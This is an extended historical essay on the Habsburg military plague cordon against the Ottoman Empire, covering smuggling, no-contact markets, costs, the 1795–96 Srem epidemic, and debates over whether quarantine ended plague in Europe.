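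Outsiders who wanted to cross illegally needed local help. In 1764 the authorities arrested six people from the Otočac regiment's district, in the far west, for helping a man named Ive Marinich cross from Bosnia. In 1769 they arrested Janko Stanojevics Kuriak, a Zemun fisherman who had been ferrying people across at night while pretending to fish. Kambič notes that some guards and officials also took bribes from smugglers. Strangers without such help were easier to catch, because after crossing they had to pass through villages where everyone knew each other.

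The authorities therefore tried to get neighbours to watch each other. They replaced scattered farms with compact villages with houses in a line, partly so that people could see what their neighbours were doing. People on the Military Border had to report neighbours who were preparing to emigrate. In 1761 the commander of Zemun told the townspeople to report all strangers discreetly, giving their names and reasons for visiting. Under a patent of 1784, an informer could receive a third of the value of smuggled goods, and there were also rewards for catching escaped convicts.

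Some people reported others on very little evidence. In 1778 Syma Lukics of Zemun informed on a boatman for negotiating with "Turks", although Lukics did not know what they had talked about.

Pešalj concludes that this mutual surveillance gave the border controls most of their strength. It clearly helped, but the records contain only people who were caught or denounced. Marin's trips would probably have left no trace if Vuck had stayed in Belgrade. So there is no way to tell whether informers exposed most illegal crossings or only a small share.

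By the 1830s, the government also let people from the Habsburg side visit Ottoman territory without quarantine if they came back the same day and a customs official stayed with them throughout to confirm that they had touched nobody. This removed one reason for sneaking across to see relatives or settle business.

### Hunger in Lika

Food was a stronger reason to cross. Lika, at the western end of the line, had taken in so many refugees from Ottoman territory that its farms could not feed them. The Karlovac district, which included Lika, supplied 18,000 border soldiers, about a quarter of the total. People bought grain in Bosnia because carrying it from the Hungarian plain was far too expensive. They paid with salt from the Adriatic coast, which the army's warehouses sold them at a discount. In 1820, a measure of salt bought three measures of grain.

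The closure of 1763 stopped this trade. In December, when the hunger was already severe, the commanding general, Baron Beck, explained to Vienna why the treasury could not make up for the shortage. The army's grain reserves were too small. Packhorses could bring grain from Karlovac, but in midwinter they would eat most or all of what they carried. Even in good years, Lika had to import food. Beck saw no solution except to reopen the Bosnian border and let people reach the salt warehouses on the coast.

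Three bad harvests followed, and eventually only a third of the Karlovac district's soldiers were fit for service. If the district was at its usual strength, about 12,000 men were unfit. The Deputation had closed the border partly to protect this source of soldiers, so the closure looks like a bad mistake even on military grounds. But the harvests caused part of the damage, and nobody can say what plague would have done if it had got in.

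The leaders of the Karlovac district asked for a way to import food at all times. In 1768 the Deputation approved weekly markets, called *Rastelle*, where buyers and sellers never touched. Each market was a long triangular enclosure, open on the boundary side and fenced to about five feet high on the other two. Ottoman traders entered through the open side, and a shorter fence across the narrow end kept them away from the Habsburg customers. An officer supervised the exchange from a guardroom. Ottoman buyers who paid in cash showed their money and dropped it into warm vinegar. Livestock counted as clean after swimming through a river or a ditch.

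Under the general sanitary law of 1770, the Karlovac district had four markets, open on Thursdays from 5 a.m. to 5 p.m. in summer and from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. in winter. Every fourth week, one of them held a livestock fair. The markets sold only food, salt and animals, which physicians thought safe from miasma. A fence separated the customers but did not stop rats or fleas in the grain from crossing.

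A more obvious flaw in the law was that it allowed the markets to open only when there was no plague in the Ottoman border area, even though plague in Bosnia was why Lika had starved. Officials later interpreted the rule more generously and kept the markets open until plague came within a day's journey of the border, about 23 km. That would have fed Lika for longer in a year like 1763, but the markets would still have closed once the disease got that near.

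The markets still spread east. Each station from Croatia to the Banat eventually ran two to four of them. The Brod station held a daily market in the town and weekly markets at four other places on the Sava. In 1777 the authorities turned the quarantine station at Mitrovica, which had little traffic, into a market that opened three times a week.

### The governors on the other side

The Habsburgs ran the cordon on their own territory, but they needed the Ottoman governors, or pashas, to tolerate it. The two sides wrote to each other daily about debts, crimes and lost property. Habsburg generals told the nearest pasha whenever they lengthened quarantine or closed a station, so that he could warn his merchants. When the Deputation closed the border to Belgrade in December 1762, it apologised for the short notice.

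Trade gave both sides a reason to get along. The Ottoman garrison of Belgrade ate Habsburg wheat, and Zemun bought Ottoman firewood throughout the century. Marin found his boatmen through this trade. In the late summer of 1762, during an epidemic, the pasha of Belgrade asked to tow barges along the Habsburg bank and fill some with wheat. The commander in Slavonia, Count Mercy, drafted a refusal and sent it to Vienna for approval. The Deputation replied that it was very lucky he had not sent it to the pasha. The peace treaty of 1739 already allowed the towing, with Habsburg soldiers following the barges at a distance to prevent contact, and selling wheat safely was good for relations.

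The pashas complained mostly about closures. Abdi Pasha, the governor of Belgrade, pointed out in 1762 that his city's customs revenue paid for the imperial library in Istanbul. With Zemun and Pančevo closed and Mehadia open, this money was going to his colleague in Vidin instead. The Deputation usually answered that an outbreak in the Habsburg lands would stop trade altogether, and both sides would lose.

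Quarantine also caused quarrels over honour. In 1761 the governor of Vidin took offence when border officials refused to let his messenger travel to Temesvár, the capital of the Banat, without quarantine. The Deputation backed its officials but stopped them from sending a long letter of explanation, warning that the Ottoman court would search every word for an admission of guilt. It told the officials to send short, polite and nearly identical replies instead.

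Buildings near the frontier caused the longest disputes, because a quarantine palisade looks much like a fortification. In 1753 the Habsburgs began to replace the rotten palisade at Zemun, part of which separated the quarantine station from the town. A crowd from Belgrade crossed over and shouted insults at the town's commander, and the Ottoman government had the work stopped. The Habsburgs finished it only in 1769, when the Ottomans were losing a war with Russia and did not want another quarrel.

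The outer station that Vienna wanted near Belgrade met the same resistance. Habsburg officials tried to calm Ottoman fears by proposing to build it on an Ottoman island in the Sava, but this only increased the suspicion. In 1762 they gave up on a new site near the border, used the existing Zemun station instead and put the main one at Banovci, about twenty kilometres inland. The Ottoman commander of Belgrade formally agreed in April 1763, after the buildings were finished. Pešalj argues that border controls like these could work efficiently only if both sides consented. That seems right for anything within sight of Belgrade's walls, but the Habsburgs built the Banovci station without waiting for Ottoman consent.

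### Smugglers, deserters and emigrants

The guards' other duties changed with the government's priorities. In the eighteenth century, the government wanted a larger population, so the guards concentrated on people leaving without permission, such as emigrants, deserters and fleeing criminals. In the 1820s, they also had to keep out undesirable immigrants. A description from 1835 no longer treats emigration as a serious problem and instead lists smuggling and the arrival of "good for nothings".

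Imbro Tkalac, who visited the cordon as a boy in the 1830s, later wrote that its main purpose was to stop the smuggling of tobacco, salt, coffee and sugar, which cost half as much on the Ottoman side. His view was cynical, but the price gap did give people a reason to evade the guards every year, even when there was no plague to fear. This made the cordon harder to enforce as a health measure, though the customs revenue also gave the Habsburgs more reason to maintain it.

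### Who paid

According to Pešalj, the stations earned the treasury a surplus of 119,388 gulden in 1821, mostly from fees for cleaning goods. The busy Slavonian stations earned the most, those in Transylvania covered their own costs, and only the two in the Karlovac district needed a subsidy. Staff cost little, and in 1770 the main station at Banovci paid its twenty-three employees a total of 3,288 gulden that year, or about 143 gulden each.

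The surplus does not include the cost of guarding the line, because the state did not pay the guards. They had to feed themselves on duty, and their families' taxes and compulsory labour covered the officers' salaries, the watch houses and the border roads. The state did pay border troops when they were on campaign elsewhere in Europe, but they still cost only a quarter as much as regular troops.

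No account book records what this labour was worth. If the state had paid each guard about 71 gulden a year, half the average salary at Banovci, the 4,179 men on duty in healthy times would have cost about 300,000 gulden a year, two and a half times the surplus of 1821. The estimate is rough, because prices changed a good deal between 1770 and 1821 and it leaves out the men travelling to and from their posts, but at any reasonable wage the cordon would have run at a loss.

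The state did make small payments in bad times. In 1762 it had to give border soldiers an allowance of two kreuzer a day, a thirtieth of a gulden. Even at that rate, 10,066 guards would have cost more than 120,000 gulden a year, about as much as all the stations earned in 1821.

The soldiers contributed mostly their time. In 1823 they owed about 150 days of service in a year without plague. They spent an average of fifty-two of those days on the cordon and most of the rest on drill and regimental duties. Cordon duty could double when plague was nearby. The burden also varied between regiments. Those with many men and a short stretch of border, such as the regiments in Lika and Ogulin, sent fewer than 200 men at a time, while those in Slavonia and parts of Transylvania sent more than 400.

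The duty was dull and lonely as well. Tkalac's brother, an officer, lived at his post, fifty steps from the boundary, in a room with one bed, one table and one chair. He brought several Walter Scott novels to pass the time. Officers and men disliked the service for as long as the Military Border existed. The service's cost and unpopularity later became arguments for abandoning the cordon.

Ordinary soldiers lived off their land and could not farm it while on duty. In 1817, men of the Gradiška regiment in Slavonia spent an average of 262 days in service, 168 of them on the cordon, which left 103 days for farming.

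## How often did plague break out behind the line?

People slipped past the guards quite often, and plague occasionally got through too. Between 1753, when the network of eighteen stations was complete, and the end of the border checks in the 1850s, at least four outbreaks with known dates occurred on the Habsburg side. The best recorded of them killed more than 3,400 people in 1795 and 1796 in Srem, the district between the lower Sava and the Danube. None approached the scale of the epidemic of the late 1730s, which had reached Buda.

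An outbreak should count as a breach only if people were infected outside a quarantine station. The three servants who fell ill at the Zemun station in 1768 after sleeping on fleeces don't count, because the station was there to catch such cases.

### The record since 1740

| Date | Place | Deaths | Probable route | Spread | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1740–44 | Transylvania, Slavonia, Srem, Hungary | 310,000, probably for the whole epidemic from 1738 | Armies in the war of 1737–39 | Much of Hungary | Certain for 1740, disputed afterwards |
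| 1755–56 | Transylvania and Bereg, a county in north-eastern Hungary | 4,000 | Carpathian passes; Bereg perhaps from Poland | Two regions | Fairly certain |
| 1770–71 | Transylvania | Unknown | Moldavia or Wallachia, in wartime | One province | Certain |
| 1795–96 | Srem | 3,435 to about 4,705 | Over the Sava from Serbia | About fifteen towns and villages | Certain, except for the route |
| Before 1801 | East Galicia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Date uncertain |
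| 1815 | Makarska, on the Dalmatian coast | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fairly certain |
| 1815–16 | Jasenovac and Hrvatska Dubica | Unknown | Probably Bosnia | Unknown | Fairly certain |
| After 1800 | Transylvania and the southern borderland | Unknown | Unknown | Scattered | Dates uncertain |

The epidemic of 1740–44 was a result of the war. Infected armies brought the disease in before the second network of stations existed, so the epidemic does not test that network. Pešalj says plague ended in Srem in August 1740, but Schultheisz (1997), in *Traditio Renovata*, lists country-wide plague in Hungary in 1742 and again in 1744, with 310,000 deaths beside the later year. Bronza gives 1742 as the end of the epidemic, though he mentions another in 1743 elsewhere in the same article. He lists none in 1744, which would be a strange omission if 310,000 people had died in that year alone, so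 the figure is more likely a total for several years.

The next entry in Schultheisz's list is for 1755–56, when plague killed 4,000 people in Transylvania and Bereg. The plague found at a Transylvanian station in November 1755 supports the date. Ill-trained peasant guards, the *plăieși*, still watched the mountain paths. Bereg did not adjoin Transylvania but did border Poland at the time, so the disease either crossed the counties in between or came separately from the north. This is the only dated outbreak after 1753 that may have spread from one province to another.

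There is no doubt that plague broke out in Transylvania in 1770–71, because Chenot wrote a whole book about it. Bronza therefore goes too far in writing that plague never appeared in the Habsburg lands after 1763. Schultheisz notes only that mortality was lower in the Transylvanian outbreak. It came while the Russians and Ottomans were fighting in the neighbouring principalities. Balázs and Foley describe the defences that the Habsburgs put up during that war as highly successful, which can be true only if success means that the disease got no further than Transylvania.

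Reports of later Transylvanian outbreaks, in the 1780s, 1810s and 1820s, are hard to confirm. Kulcsár (2020), in *What to look out for during a plague*, writes that plague still struck here and there in the nineteenth century, mainly in Transylvania and the southern borderland. That fits the reports from the 1810s and 1820s, but Kulcsár gives no dates. Schultheisz's list of plague epidemics includes none of the three outbreaks. It ends with sporadic Transylvanian cases in 1795 and leaves out Srem, where thousands died that year, so he may have mistakenly placed the Srem epidemic in Transylvania.

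The remaining entries are based on the titles of other works. *Prilog poznavanju prilika u Vukovaru tijekom epidemije kuge 1795/96* (Maksić 2023) cites a study of plague in 1815–16 at Jasenovac and Hrvatska Dubica, on the Military Border close to Bosnia; an 1801 book with an appendix on plague in East Galicia, which the Habsburgs had taken from Poland in 1772; and a volume on plague at Makarska in 1815. Makarska is in Dalmatia, which had only just returned to Habsburg rule in 1815, so it was never behind the old line.

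The Jasenovac outbreak came when epidemics were affecting the wider region. *Suzbijanje epidemija u novovekovnoj Srbiji* (2022), a collection of essays on epidemics in Serbia, lists 1813–15 and 1817–18 as epidemic years there. This helps explain why men of the Gradiška regiment, on the Sava, spent 168 days on the cordon in 1817. The last firmly dated plague cases are those at Jasenovac and Dubica, but given Kulcsár's remark, there may have been later ones.

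### How plague got to Irig

The army ruled the southern belt of Srem as part of the Military Border, while a civil county administration ruled the rest, including Irig, a crowded market town of 4,813 people. In July 1795 Anđelija Nedeljković of Irig visited sick relatives in Krnješevci, a village in the army's belt. She died on 22 July.

Nobody knows for certain how plague reached Krnješevci. Serbia also had plague in 1795, so a person or goods probably carried it over the river. An infected traveller could have crossed legally. Since 1785, people coming from a province that officials believed to be healthy could enter without quarantine, so a late report from Serbia would have been enough to let a sick person through. Smuggled goods are an equally likely source. Bronza describes a case from 1756 in which smugglers working with merchants on both banks of the Una tried to bring six bales of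 Bosnian sheepskins across by boat at night.

Several poor people died in one quarter of Irig, and the district surgeon diagnosed putrid fever. He examined two of the bodies a second time and kept to his diagnosis. It was a familiar one, and the deaths could be explained by poor families eating badly baked bread from the new harvest too early. Some townspeople recognised the symptoms of plague anyway, and a few of them left.

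The county physician, Andrea Buday, arrived at the beginning of August and needed several days to identify plague and trace it to Nedeljković's visit. According to the contemporary diarist Sava Tekelija, the deputy head of the county then announced the news before posting guards around the town, and many people fled. Another witness, Petar Runjanin, complained that the county gentlemen held commissions and the doctors argued over whether it was plague while the disease spread.

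More than 400 people in Irig had died by the end of August. Deaths had risen from one to 400 in forty days, doubling about every five days. The rate was surely not that steady, but at that pace a two-week delay would multiply the deaths by eight.

The parish priest, Stevan Vezilić, noted in a gospel book that twenty to thirty-five people were dying in a day. Maksić (2019), in *Pravoslavno svećenstvo Slavonije i Srijema u borbi s kugom tijekom XVIII. stoljeća*, quotes his advice to send the sick to hospital and get everyone else out of the house, because otherwise they would all die. This was good advice for rat-borne plague. The epidemic in Irig ended on 10 February 1796 by the Orthodox calendar (21 February by the modern one), the feast of Saint Haralampije, and many children born in the town afterwards were named after him.

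### How the authorities contained it

The army had reacted much faster than the county. When word of plague reached the local authorities on the Military Border, a man named Aksentije Milutinović posted guards all round Krnješevci and had ditches and thorn barriers made between the army's territory and the civil county. Maksić credits him with saving the other Border villages. But the cordon round Krnješevci either had gaps or came too late, because Nedeljković got in and out, and a refugee from the village reached Mirkovci, another Border settlement well to the west, near Vinkovci.

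Julijana Borovac of Vukovar met this refugee in Mirkovci. She returned home on 12 August and died before the end of the month. Vemija Gavrilović, an old woman from the same town, washed her body. The physician Michael Gellei arrived from Novi Sad in early September, and on his first day he found signs of plague on Gavrilović and on her daughter, who had just died. By then the disease had been in Vukovar for about twenty days, at least as long as it had gone unrecognised in Irig.

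Gellei's next measures probably made the difference. He found the first signs of plague in several more families in the Brdo quarter, so he closed the whole quarter, with 226 people in it, and posted guards in front of every house. He also had water brought in, and food for the poorest.

Most people in Vukovar did not believe Gellei. They attributed Borovac's death to snakebite, though the district had no venomous snakes, and said that Gavrilović's daughter had died because her husband beat her. Traders had reason to fear a closure. Maksić adds that the authorities did not want to hear of plague in Mirkovci because it would have cast doubt on the security of the Military Border. Franz von Schraud, the physician in charge of fighting the epidemic in Srem, backed Gellei. He thought it better to take some unnecessary precautions than to act too late.

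At the end of September the people confined in Brdo rebelled, and about thirty broke out. Jovan Bakalović, the town's headman, searched farmsteads, vineyards and bushes until he had brought them all back. On the first two days of October guards moved the inhabitants to a new camp outside the town, and surgeons walked with them to make sure nobody dropped anything from an infected house. The camp had fifty-six huts for the sick, most of them dug into the ground, and a long building with 140 rooms for families who had been in contact with them.

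Guards closed off the rest of the old town too. On the bridge over the river Vuka, officials opened a *Rastell*, a no-contact market like those on the Ottoman border, where the inhabitants could buy food from people on the healthy side. The Franciscan friar Grgur Peštalić, who lived through the epidemic, thought that without relief from the emperor, more people might have died of hunger than of plague.

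Schraud's figures for the whole epidemic, as Maksić gives them, show how different Irig and Vukovar were. The third row is the total minus both towns.

| Place | Inhabitants | Cases | Deaths | Share of inhabitants who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irig | 4,813 | 3,389 | 2,548 | 53% |
| Vukovar | 5,615 | 137 | 58 | 1% |
| Eleven other places | 9,182 | 1,033 | 829 | 9% |
| Total | 19,610 | 4,559 | 3,435 | 18% |

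Schraud's count is too low. Maksić went through the parish registers of Vukovar and found 86 likely plague deaths, where Schraud had 58. One of those Schraud missed was Maria Bakalović, the headman's wife. If he missed a third of the dead everywhere, the true total would be about 5,100, but that is hard to believe because it would mean almost four-fifths of Irig died. The Franciscans' figure of about 4,705 is possible. Schraud's list of thirteen affected places also omits Krnješevci, where the outbreak began, and Karlovci, where the Orthodox metropolitan wrote that plague had appeared and soon disappeared.

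The contrast between Irig and Vukovar still holds. Both were crowded trading towns with adjoining houses, and in both the doctors were late. Maksić therefore attributes the difference to Gellei's decision to lock down one quarter before plague had reached the others. The season may also have helped, since Irig's epidemic took off in high summer and Vukovar's had only the autumn to grow. A comparison of just two towns can't separate the effect of the lockdown from that of the season.

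Force alone was not enough. Schraud wrote that people in Irig and Neradin ignored every written order and grew more disobedient as things got worse. Families hid the sick and buried the dead in secret. The government asked the Orthodox clergy for help. In December the metropolitan, Stefan Stratimirović, told his priests to announce that anyone who defied the health measures was defying God and would be expelled from the Church.

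### Why the border needed a second line behind it

Inner lines existed before the permanent cordon. In the 1720s, according to Pešalj, the Sanitary Court Commission had reserve cordons on the Tisza, Sava, Drava, Una and Kupa, with their own posts, patrols and quarantine stations, and everyone who crossed them had to show health papers. In 1712 and 1713 such lines were the only defence, and they failed. In 1795, by contrast, officials had to contain an epidemic that started in one village, rather than one that had already spread all over Hungary.

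The border quarantine kept the number of outbreaks low. Suppressing the epidemic in Srem took seven months and required guards at house doors and a new camp, and thousands of people still died. If plague had crossed the Sava in most of the century's 41 plague years in Serbia and Bosnia, perhaps at several points at once, there would not have been enough physicians and soldiers to do for every town what Gellei did for Vukovar.

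But the border could never stop every carrier. Once one had crossed, another week of quarantine at Zemun could not protect Irig. Only people on the spot could stop the disease, by recognising it and quickly closing off the right houses. The permanent stations helped a little with this too, because they gave the authorities news of plague on the Ottoman side, and a physician who knows there is plague in Serbia is less likely to mistake it for putrid fever.

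The two defences were weaker together than they looked because they were not fully independent. Both relied on the same border soldiers and the same few medical men who could tell plague from other fevers. War could disable both at once, as it had in 1737–39. Officials who were proud of the border also had a motive to deny that plague had crossed it, as Gellei found in the case of Mirkovci.

### Neighbours without a permanent land cordon

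Venice had the same problem in Dalmatia, where its territory met Ottoman Bosnia and Herzegovina. In Mlinarić and Lazanin's (2021) comparison of the two regions, Dalmatia relied on control centres around its ports, while Slavonia had stations along a guarded land border. Pešalj explains that when there was no plague, Ottoman merchants gathered at the Dalmatian border, and Venetian soldiers escorted them as a group to a port such as Split, kept them away from the inhabitants, and escorted them back when the merchants had finished their business. Only merchants who wanted to stay longer or sail on had to go into quarantine at Split, where Venice had opened a station in 1592. When there was plague in Bosnia or Herzegovina, Venice set up a temporary cordon.

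This was cheap and convenient, but it removed the waiting period that could reveal a hidden infection. Dalmatia had plague in 1731, 1733, 1763–64, 1766, 1771 and 1783–84. One of these epidemics ravaged Split and reached the island of Brač.

Dalmatia had four outbreaks between 1753 and 1797, when Venice lost it, and the Habsburg lands had three with firm dates. The totals are close, but Dalmatia was a narrow strip of coast with a far shorter border. The years around 1783 make a better comparison, because there was plague in Bosnia, which bordered both Dalmatia and the Habsburg lands. Franciscan chronicles put the deaths there between 1781 and 1785 at about 120,000. Such round numbers are not very reliable, but the epidemic was clearly terrible. It spread to Dalmatia, while Habsburg Croatia and Slavonia have no firmly dated outbreak for those years.

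Because the sea lay between them, Venice could cut Dalmatia off, as it did in 1766. It also put up temporary land cordons in Istria, further up the coast, in 1743 and 1783–84. Konstantinidou and colleagues report that Venice likewise cut all links with an Ionian island as soon as anyone suspected plague there, and reopened trade only when the emergency was over. The four main islands had eight epidemics in the seventeenth century and three in the eighteenth, in 1728, 1743 and 1760. Two of those three took hold because of a wrong diagnosis or a late report to the authorities, as in Irig. In the seventeenth century, plague had mostly escaped from the quarantine houses through negligence.

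Russia shows what could happen without a sea or a working second line. Pešalj knows of no permanent controls on the Russian or Polish borders with the Ottoman Empire, where the authorities usually set up quarantine stations only when an epidemic threatened. Russian checkpoints were good enough in peacetime. But the chapter *Surviving Plague, Mixing Races* notes that war exposed the Russian army to plague in 1710, 1737 and 1770–71, and the third time it reached Moscow despite a border quarantine.

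The plague that reached Moscow started among Russian troops at Focșani, in Moldavia, in January 1770. Their general made the army doctors keep quiet about it, and he died of plague that May. The army needed reinforcements and supplies from home, so it could not hold everyone at the border for weeks, and by August there was plague in Bryansk, well inside Russia. In December the chief physician of Moscow's general hospital recognised a case. The doctor responsible for the city's health did not believe him, and in January was still denying that it was plague. More than 20,000 people died in Moscow in September 1771. Estimates of the city's total losses range from about 50,000 to 100,000, out of some 300,000 inhabitants.

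Transylvania also had plague in the same two years, probably from the same source, since it lay beside the war. But the Habsburgs were not fighting, so they could hold people at the passes. Poland fared worse when the disease spread there in 1770, but a comparable count of Polish epidemics is hard to find.

The only figure for Wallachia and Moldavia is a count of forty-five plague years in the century. The list Bronza uses also gives Bulgaria just eighteen. That seems far too low for a country on the main road between Serbia and Istanbul, where the count is sixty-four. Fewer people in Bulgaria probably recorded outbreaks, and the same may be true of the mountain districts on the Habsburg side.

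### What the count implies

Between 1753 and 1853, there were four outbreaks behind the line with firm dates: 1755–56, 1770–71, 1795–96 and 1815–16. An outbreak in East Galicia brings the total to five. The count least favourable to the cordon would be nine, adding Makarska, which lay outside the line, and the unconfirmed Transylvanian outbreaks of the 1780s, 1810s and 1820s.

Five breaches in a hundred years is a 5 per cent chance of a breach in any one year, if the risk was constant and one breach did not make another more likely. The chance of ten years without a breach is then 0.95^10, or 60 per cent. The usual formula, e^(−n), allows a breach at any moment rather than at most once a year. Here n is the average number of breaches in the period, which is 0.5 for a decade, so the chance is 61 per cent.

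| Breaches per century | Chance of a clear decade | Chance of a clear century |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 41% | 0.01% |

The actual dates fit this quite well. Of the ten decades starting in 1753, five or six had no breach, depending on when plague was in East Galicia. An official could easily have spent ten years on the border without seeing a breach, and might have concluded that the cordon never failed. Over a century, at least one breach was almost certain, whichever of these counts is used.

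A century without a widespread epidemic is much more likely than a century without a breach. Suppose the authorities contained nine out of ten breaches locally. Five breaches a century would then lead to one widespread epidemic every two centuries on average, and the chance of having none in a hundred years would again be 61 per cent. If they contained only eight out of ten, that chance would fall to 37 per cent.

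Nobody knows what share of breaches the authorities could be expected to contain. Five cases are very few to go on, even if all five breaches stayed local, which is doubtful for Bereg and unknown for East Galicia. If the true success rate was 90 per cent, the authorities had a 59 per cent chance of containing all five. If it was only 55 per cent, they still had about a 5 per cent chance of doing so, and the chance of a century without a wide epidemic was 11 per cent.

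The assumption of a constant risk is also wrong, because the danger rose whenever Serbia, Bosnia or Wallachia had an epidemic. Breaches would therefore cluster, making decades without one somewhat more common for the same total number. War was a bigger problem, because it could let in more infections and leave fewer soldiers to contain them. In that case, multiplying the average number of infections by the average chance of failing to contain one understates the risk. But war did not always lead to an epidemic. Serbia had plague in 1788–91, while the Habsburgs were again fighting the Ottomans, and Schultheisz lists no plague epidemic in Hungary for those years.

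## Did the cordon keep plague out of central Europe?

No plague epidemic spread widely through the Habsburg lands after the 1740s, although the disease was active just across the border for almost another century. The cordon, together with the officials who contained the outbreaks that got through, was probably the main reason Hungary escaped. Its effect on Vienna and Bohemia is harder to judge. The cordon can't explain why plague left Europe as a whole, because most of western Europe was free of the disease before the cordon existed.

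Historians who credit the cordon don't always claim the same thing. The most modest claim is that it reduced the number of infected people and fleas entering the Habsburg lands. A stronger claim is that it prevented large epidemics in central Europe, and a still stronger one is that quarantine ended plague in Europe. The first claim can be true without the second. If epidemics in southern Hungary usually died out before they reached Vienna, for example, the cordon could have stopped nine carriers in ten without making any difference to the capital.

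Staff found plague inside the stations, which is direct evidence that the cordon reduced importations. They found it at a Transylvanian station in November 1755, and in 1768 among the servants who slept on fleeces at Zemun. Adam Chenot saw other cases develop in the stations. Without the station at Zemun, a merchant could have taken those fleeces straight to a buyer. Most such arrivals might not have started an epidemic, but it would be surprising if none had over a hundred years.

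Plague was also a good target for this kind of control. In *When we don't have a cure or a vaccine, what works?*, Davenport (2025) argues that quarantine and isolation worked best against diseases that were not highly infectious, or that spread by routes people could block fairly easily. These measures would probably have done little against measles. People with plague became obviously ill within days, and the disease usually needed fleas to carry it, so isolating people and cleaning their clothes could prevent much of its spread.

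### What historians have claimed

Later historians of the cordon have drawn heavily on Erna Lesky's 1957 article about the "Austrian plague front" and Gunther Rothenberg's 1973 article, whose title links the cordon to the control of plague. Pešalj relies on Lesky for much of the history of the stations, but thinks Rothenberg starts the story far too late. Laws and official papers are good evidence of what the Habsburgs built and when, but they can't show what plague would have done without the cordon.

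In 2013, Ingrao and Pešalj called the cordon an unparalleled public health institution that effectively blocked the spread of plague from the Ottoman Balkans. In his longer 2019 study, Pešalj wrote that it gave "adequate protection". The weaker claim fits the record better, since thousands of people died of plague in Srem in 1795 and 1796.

Daniel Panzac saw the cordon's permanence as the Habsburgs' own innovation, but his best evidence for quarantine comes from the Ottoman side. He pointed out that plague ended in the Balkans in the early 1840s, when a network of quarantine stations on the coasts and inland began to separate the empire's European provinces. *The End of Plague in Europe* (Stenseth, Dean and Bramanti, 2022) lists this among the main explanations historians have offered. The timing does not prove cause, but it suggests that quarantine could end plague in a region that had suffered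 from it for centuries, which makes the case for the Habsburg cordon more believable.

Paul Slack's 1981 article dealt with Britain, which the cordon could protect only indirectly. In Davenport's summary, Slack argued that better control on the continent meant fewer infected ships reached British ports, and that stricter quarantine stopped more of those that did. His evidence came partly from how English epidemics began. Macfarlane reports in *Theories to explain the decline of plague* (2002) that Slack found each wave started in ports such as Hull, Yarmouth, Plymouth and London. Plague could then spread from town to town for several years, but it always died out and had to be reintroduced from abroad.

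Slack has since become more cautious. In *The last great plagues in Europe* (2021), he writes that nobody can now argue with any confidence that quarantine completely banished plague from Europe. He changed his view because ancient DNA research suggested that some strains had probably been in the west for more than a century while new ones were arriving from the east. If so, keeping plague out could not have been enough to end it. He still thinks quarantine may well have protected most of France from the Marseille epidemic of 1720, and parts of Germany from plague around the Baltic a decade earlier. He also thinks all these efforts together made plague much less likely to return.

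Others read the genetic evidence differently. In *Assessing the origins of the European Plagues following the Black Death* (2021), Bramanti and colleagues found it more plausible that plague came back to Europe repeatedly over four centuries than that it entered once and stayed. *A genomic and historical synthesis of plague in 18th century Eurasia* (2020) adds a genome from eighteenth-century Chechnya and points to a reservoir outside Europe from which plague spread west in several waves. If these researchers are right, there were more importations for border controls to stop than Slack now allows. However, Bramanti and colleagues note that most records of importation come from harbours, so their argument supports port quarantine more than it supports guarding the Sava.

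Pannier (2023) writes in *From Crisis Management towards a Mediterranean Model?* that most historians think quarantine in the Mediterranean was pivotal to the disappearance of plague from western Europe. That claim is about ports, so historians can agree with it and still doubt that the land cordon mattered much outside the Habsburg lands.

### Most of the west was already free of plague

The cordon became permanent in 1728. These dates, mostly from Davenport and Pešalj, show how much of the retreat had already happened by then:

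| Region | When plague ended or began to retreat | Could the cordon have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 1647 | No |
| England and Wales | 1660s | No |
| Italy, Spain and Portugal | Retreat from the 1670s | No |
| Vienna | After the epidemic of 1713 | No, but it may have prevented a return |
| Scandinavia and the Baltic | About 1715 | No |
| Provence | 1722 | No |
| Central Hungary | 1740s | Partly |
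| Moscow and central Russia | 1772 | No |
| The Balkans | About 1840 | No |

There were a few later outbreaks in the west, such as one at Messina in Sicily in 1743, which the authorities contained.

Even Vienna had its last epidemic fifteen years before the cordon became permanent, so the cordon did not drive plague out of anywhere except perhaps Hungary. It might, however, explain why plague didn't come back to the Habsburg lands between the 1740s and about 1840. That would be a smaller achievement than ending plague in Europe, but plague's absence still needs an explanation because the disease was so close.

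Plague's retreat in the west also made the cordon more useful. If plague had still been common in Germany and northern Italy, guards on the Sava could not have kept it out of Austria. By the 1730s, it was most likely to enter through the Ottoman land border, the ports or, third, Poland, so the Habsburgs could concentrate on those routes. Countries further west also benefited, because an epidemic that never crossed Hungary could not go on to Bavaria or Saxony, though nobody knows how often plague would have spread that far without the cordon.

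#### Why did quarantine start to work?

Macfarlane argues that the timing of plague's retreat counts against quarantine in general. Italian cities had tried to isolate plague from the beginning, mostly without success, and he finds it hard to see why the same methods should suddenly have worked everywhere in the 1660s. He also quotes a collection of historical studies that found no noticeable improvement in quarantine from 1660 until at least the end of the eighteenth century.

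This is a good objection, but it makes the change look more sudden than it was. Plague left western Europe over about seventy-five years, from the 1640s to the 1720s, and controls improved during that time too. Temporary cordons kept plague out of Paris in 1667–68, and late in the century central governments began taking over health controls from individual cities. The historian Michael Flinn, whom Macfarlane also quotes, thought that vigorous local action suppressed outbreaks in the seventeenth century and that national governments then kept infection out in the eighteenth.

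Moderate improvements could also have had a sudden effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each infected district passed plague to 1.2 others on average. An epidemic could then keep spreading across the continent as long as there were new districts to infect. If better controls prevented a quarter of these transfers, the average would fall to 0.9, and each new arrival of plague would infect about ten districts in all before dying out. If they prevented half, the average would be 0.6 and the total only two or three districts. This example shows how methods that had seemed futile for 300 years could start to work without any major new technique, and how each state's controls made its neighbours safer.

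### The rival explanations

Most rival explanations were first proposed to explain why plague left England. The Habsburg case is a harder test because they must explain both why large epidemics stopped in Hungary and why plague continued for nearly a century more in Serbia, on the other bank of the same river.

#### Resistant rats

The historian Andrew Appleby proposed in 1980 that rats had gradually become resistant to plague. A resistant rat survives the infection, so its fleas stay on it instead of moving to people. Slack replied that plague was as infectious and deadly as ever in Turkey in the late seventeenth century, which he thought was evidence against growing resistance in either rats or people.

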